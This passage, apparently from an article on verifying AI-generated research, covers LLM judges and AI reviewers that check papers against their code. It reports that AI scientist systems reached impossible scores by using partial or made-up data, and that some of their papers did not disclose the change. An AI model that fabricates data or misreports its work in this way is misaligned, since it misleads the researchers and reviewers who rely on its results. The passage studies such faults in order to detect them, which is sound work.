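Part of their case comes from a test of two research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. They invented a classification task and secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so even a program that had learned the task perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%. Three of the AI Scientist's 20 runs reported 100%, and a fourth reported 97%. In these runs, the system had used only part of the data or made up its own. Some of its papers didn't mention the change, and neither did two by Agent Laboratory. These omissions are gaps between paper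 and code, and the scores looked impossible only because of the planted errors.

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the extra files help an LLM judge find four faults: choosing unsuitable benchmarks, letting test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results by their test scores. For each fault, they gave the judge 200 projects, half of which had the fault.

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
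|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects detected | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

With only the paper, the judge was about as accurate as a coin toss. With the files, accuracy rose most for test data used in training, from 46% to 80%, and this fault is usually visible in the code. None of the four faults is a mismatch between the described method and the code, so the experiment doesn't measure how many such mismatches the files would reveal. The gain could well be larger for them, since they often leave no trace in the paper.

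The false alarms would be a serious problem. If 20 of 100 submissions had a fault, the judge would correctly flag about 16 of them and wrongly flag 24 of the other 80, and someone would have to go through all 40. Logs can also be incomplete or altered. The researchers planted faults in the code for some of their test cases and edited the logs to match, and a dishonest author could edit logs to hide a fault. The rule could also shut out authors who can't release their code.

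### Reviewers that read the code

AI reviewers can already do some of this inspection. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues gave three of them the manuscripts of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, along with any source code the authors had submitted (74% of the papers had some). The reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all since superseded. Forty-five scientists judged 2,960 criticisms from the AI reviews and the journals' human reviews.

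The scientists also wrote 132 comments praising the AI reviewers, 28 of them about reading the code. In several cases, reading the code revealed bugs, test data used in training, or differences between the method described and the one implemented. The comments don't show what share of mismatches the reviewers caught, because the scientists volunteered them and nobody had listed the mismatches in advance.

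For example, one paper uses a neural network to model the electrons in a solid. Its main formula multiplies two determinants (numbers calculated from square tables of values), one for each direction of the electrons' spin, but its algorithm multiplies two identical ones. The AI reviewer opened the code and found that it supported two modes, one with a separate determinant for each spin and one with a single determinant for all the electrons. A reader therefore couldn't tell which version had produced the results. The expert was impressed, and admitted to rarely checking code because it takes so long. The reviewer had found an ambiguity, but confirming a mismatch would have required a record of which mode was used.

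AI reviewers also made more mistakes than the best human reviewer of each paper. The scientists judged 82% to 86% of the AI criticisms correct, compared with 92% of that reviewer's. A common mistake was to report something as missing when it was there. One AI reviewer complained that a study of air pollution hadn't corrected a known bias in its data, although the manuscript devoted an equation and several lines to the correction. This matters for paper-code gaps because a checker would be looking for missing components.

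Kim and colleagues blame the volume of material. When an agent has read more than it can hold at once, it summarizes what came before and loses details. Half of the papers had at least 18 code files, and one had 8,285. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much, because they may well overlook the same mismatches. Two AI reviewers raised the same criticism more often than two human reviewers did (21% of the pairs of criticisms compared, against 3%).
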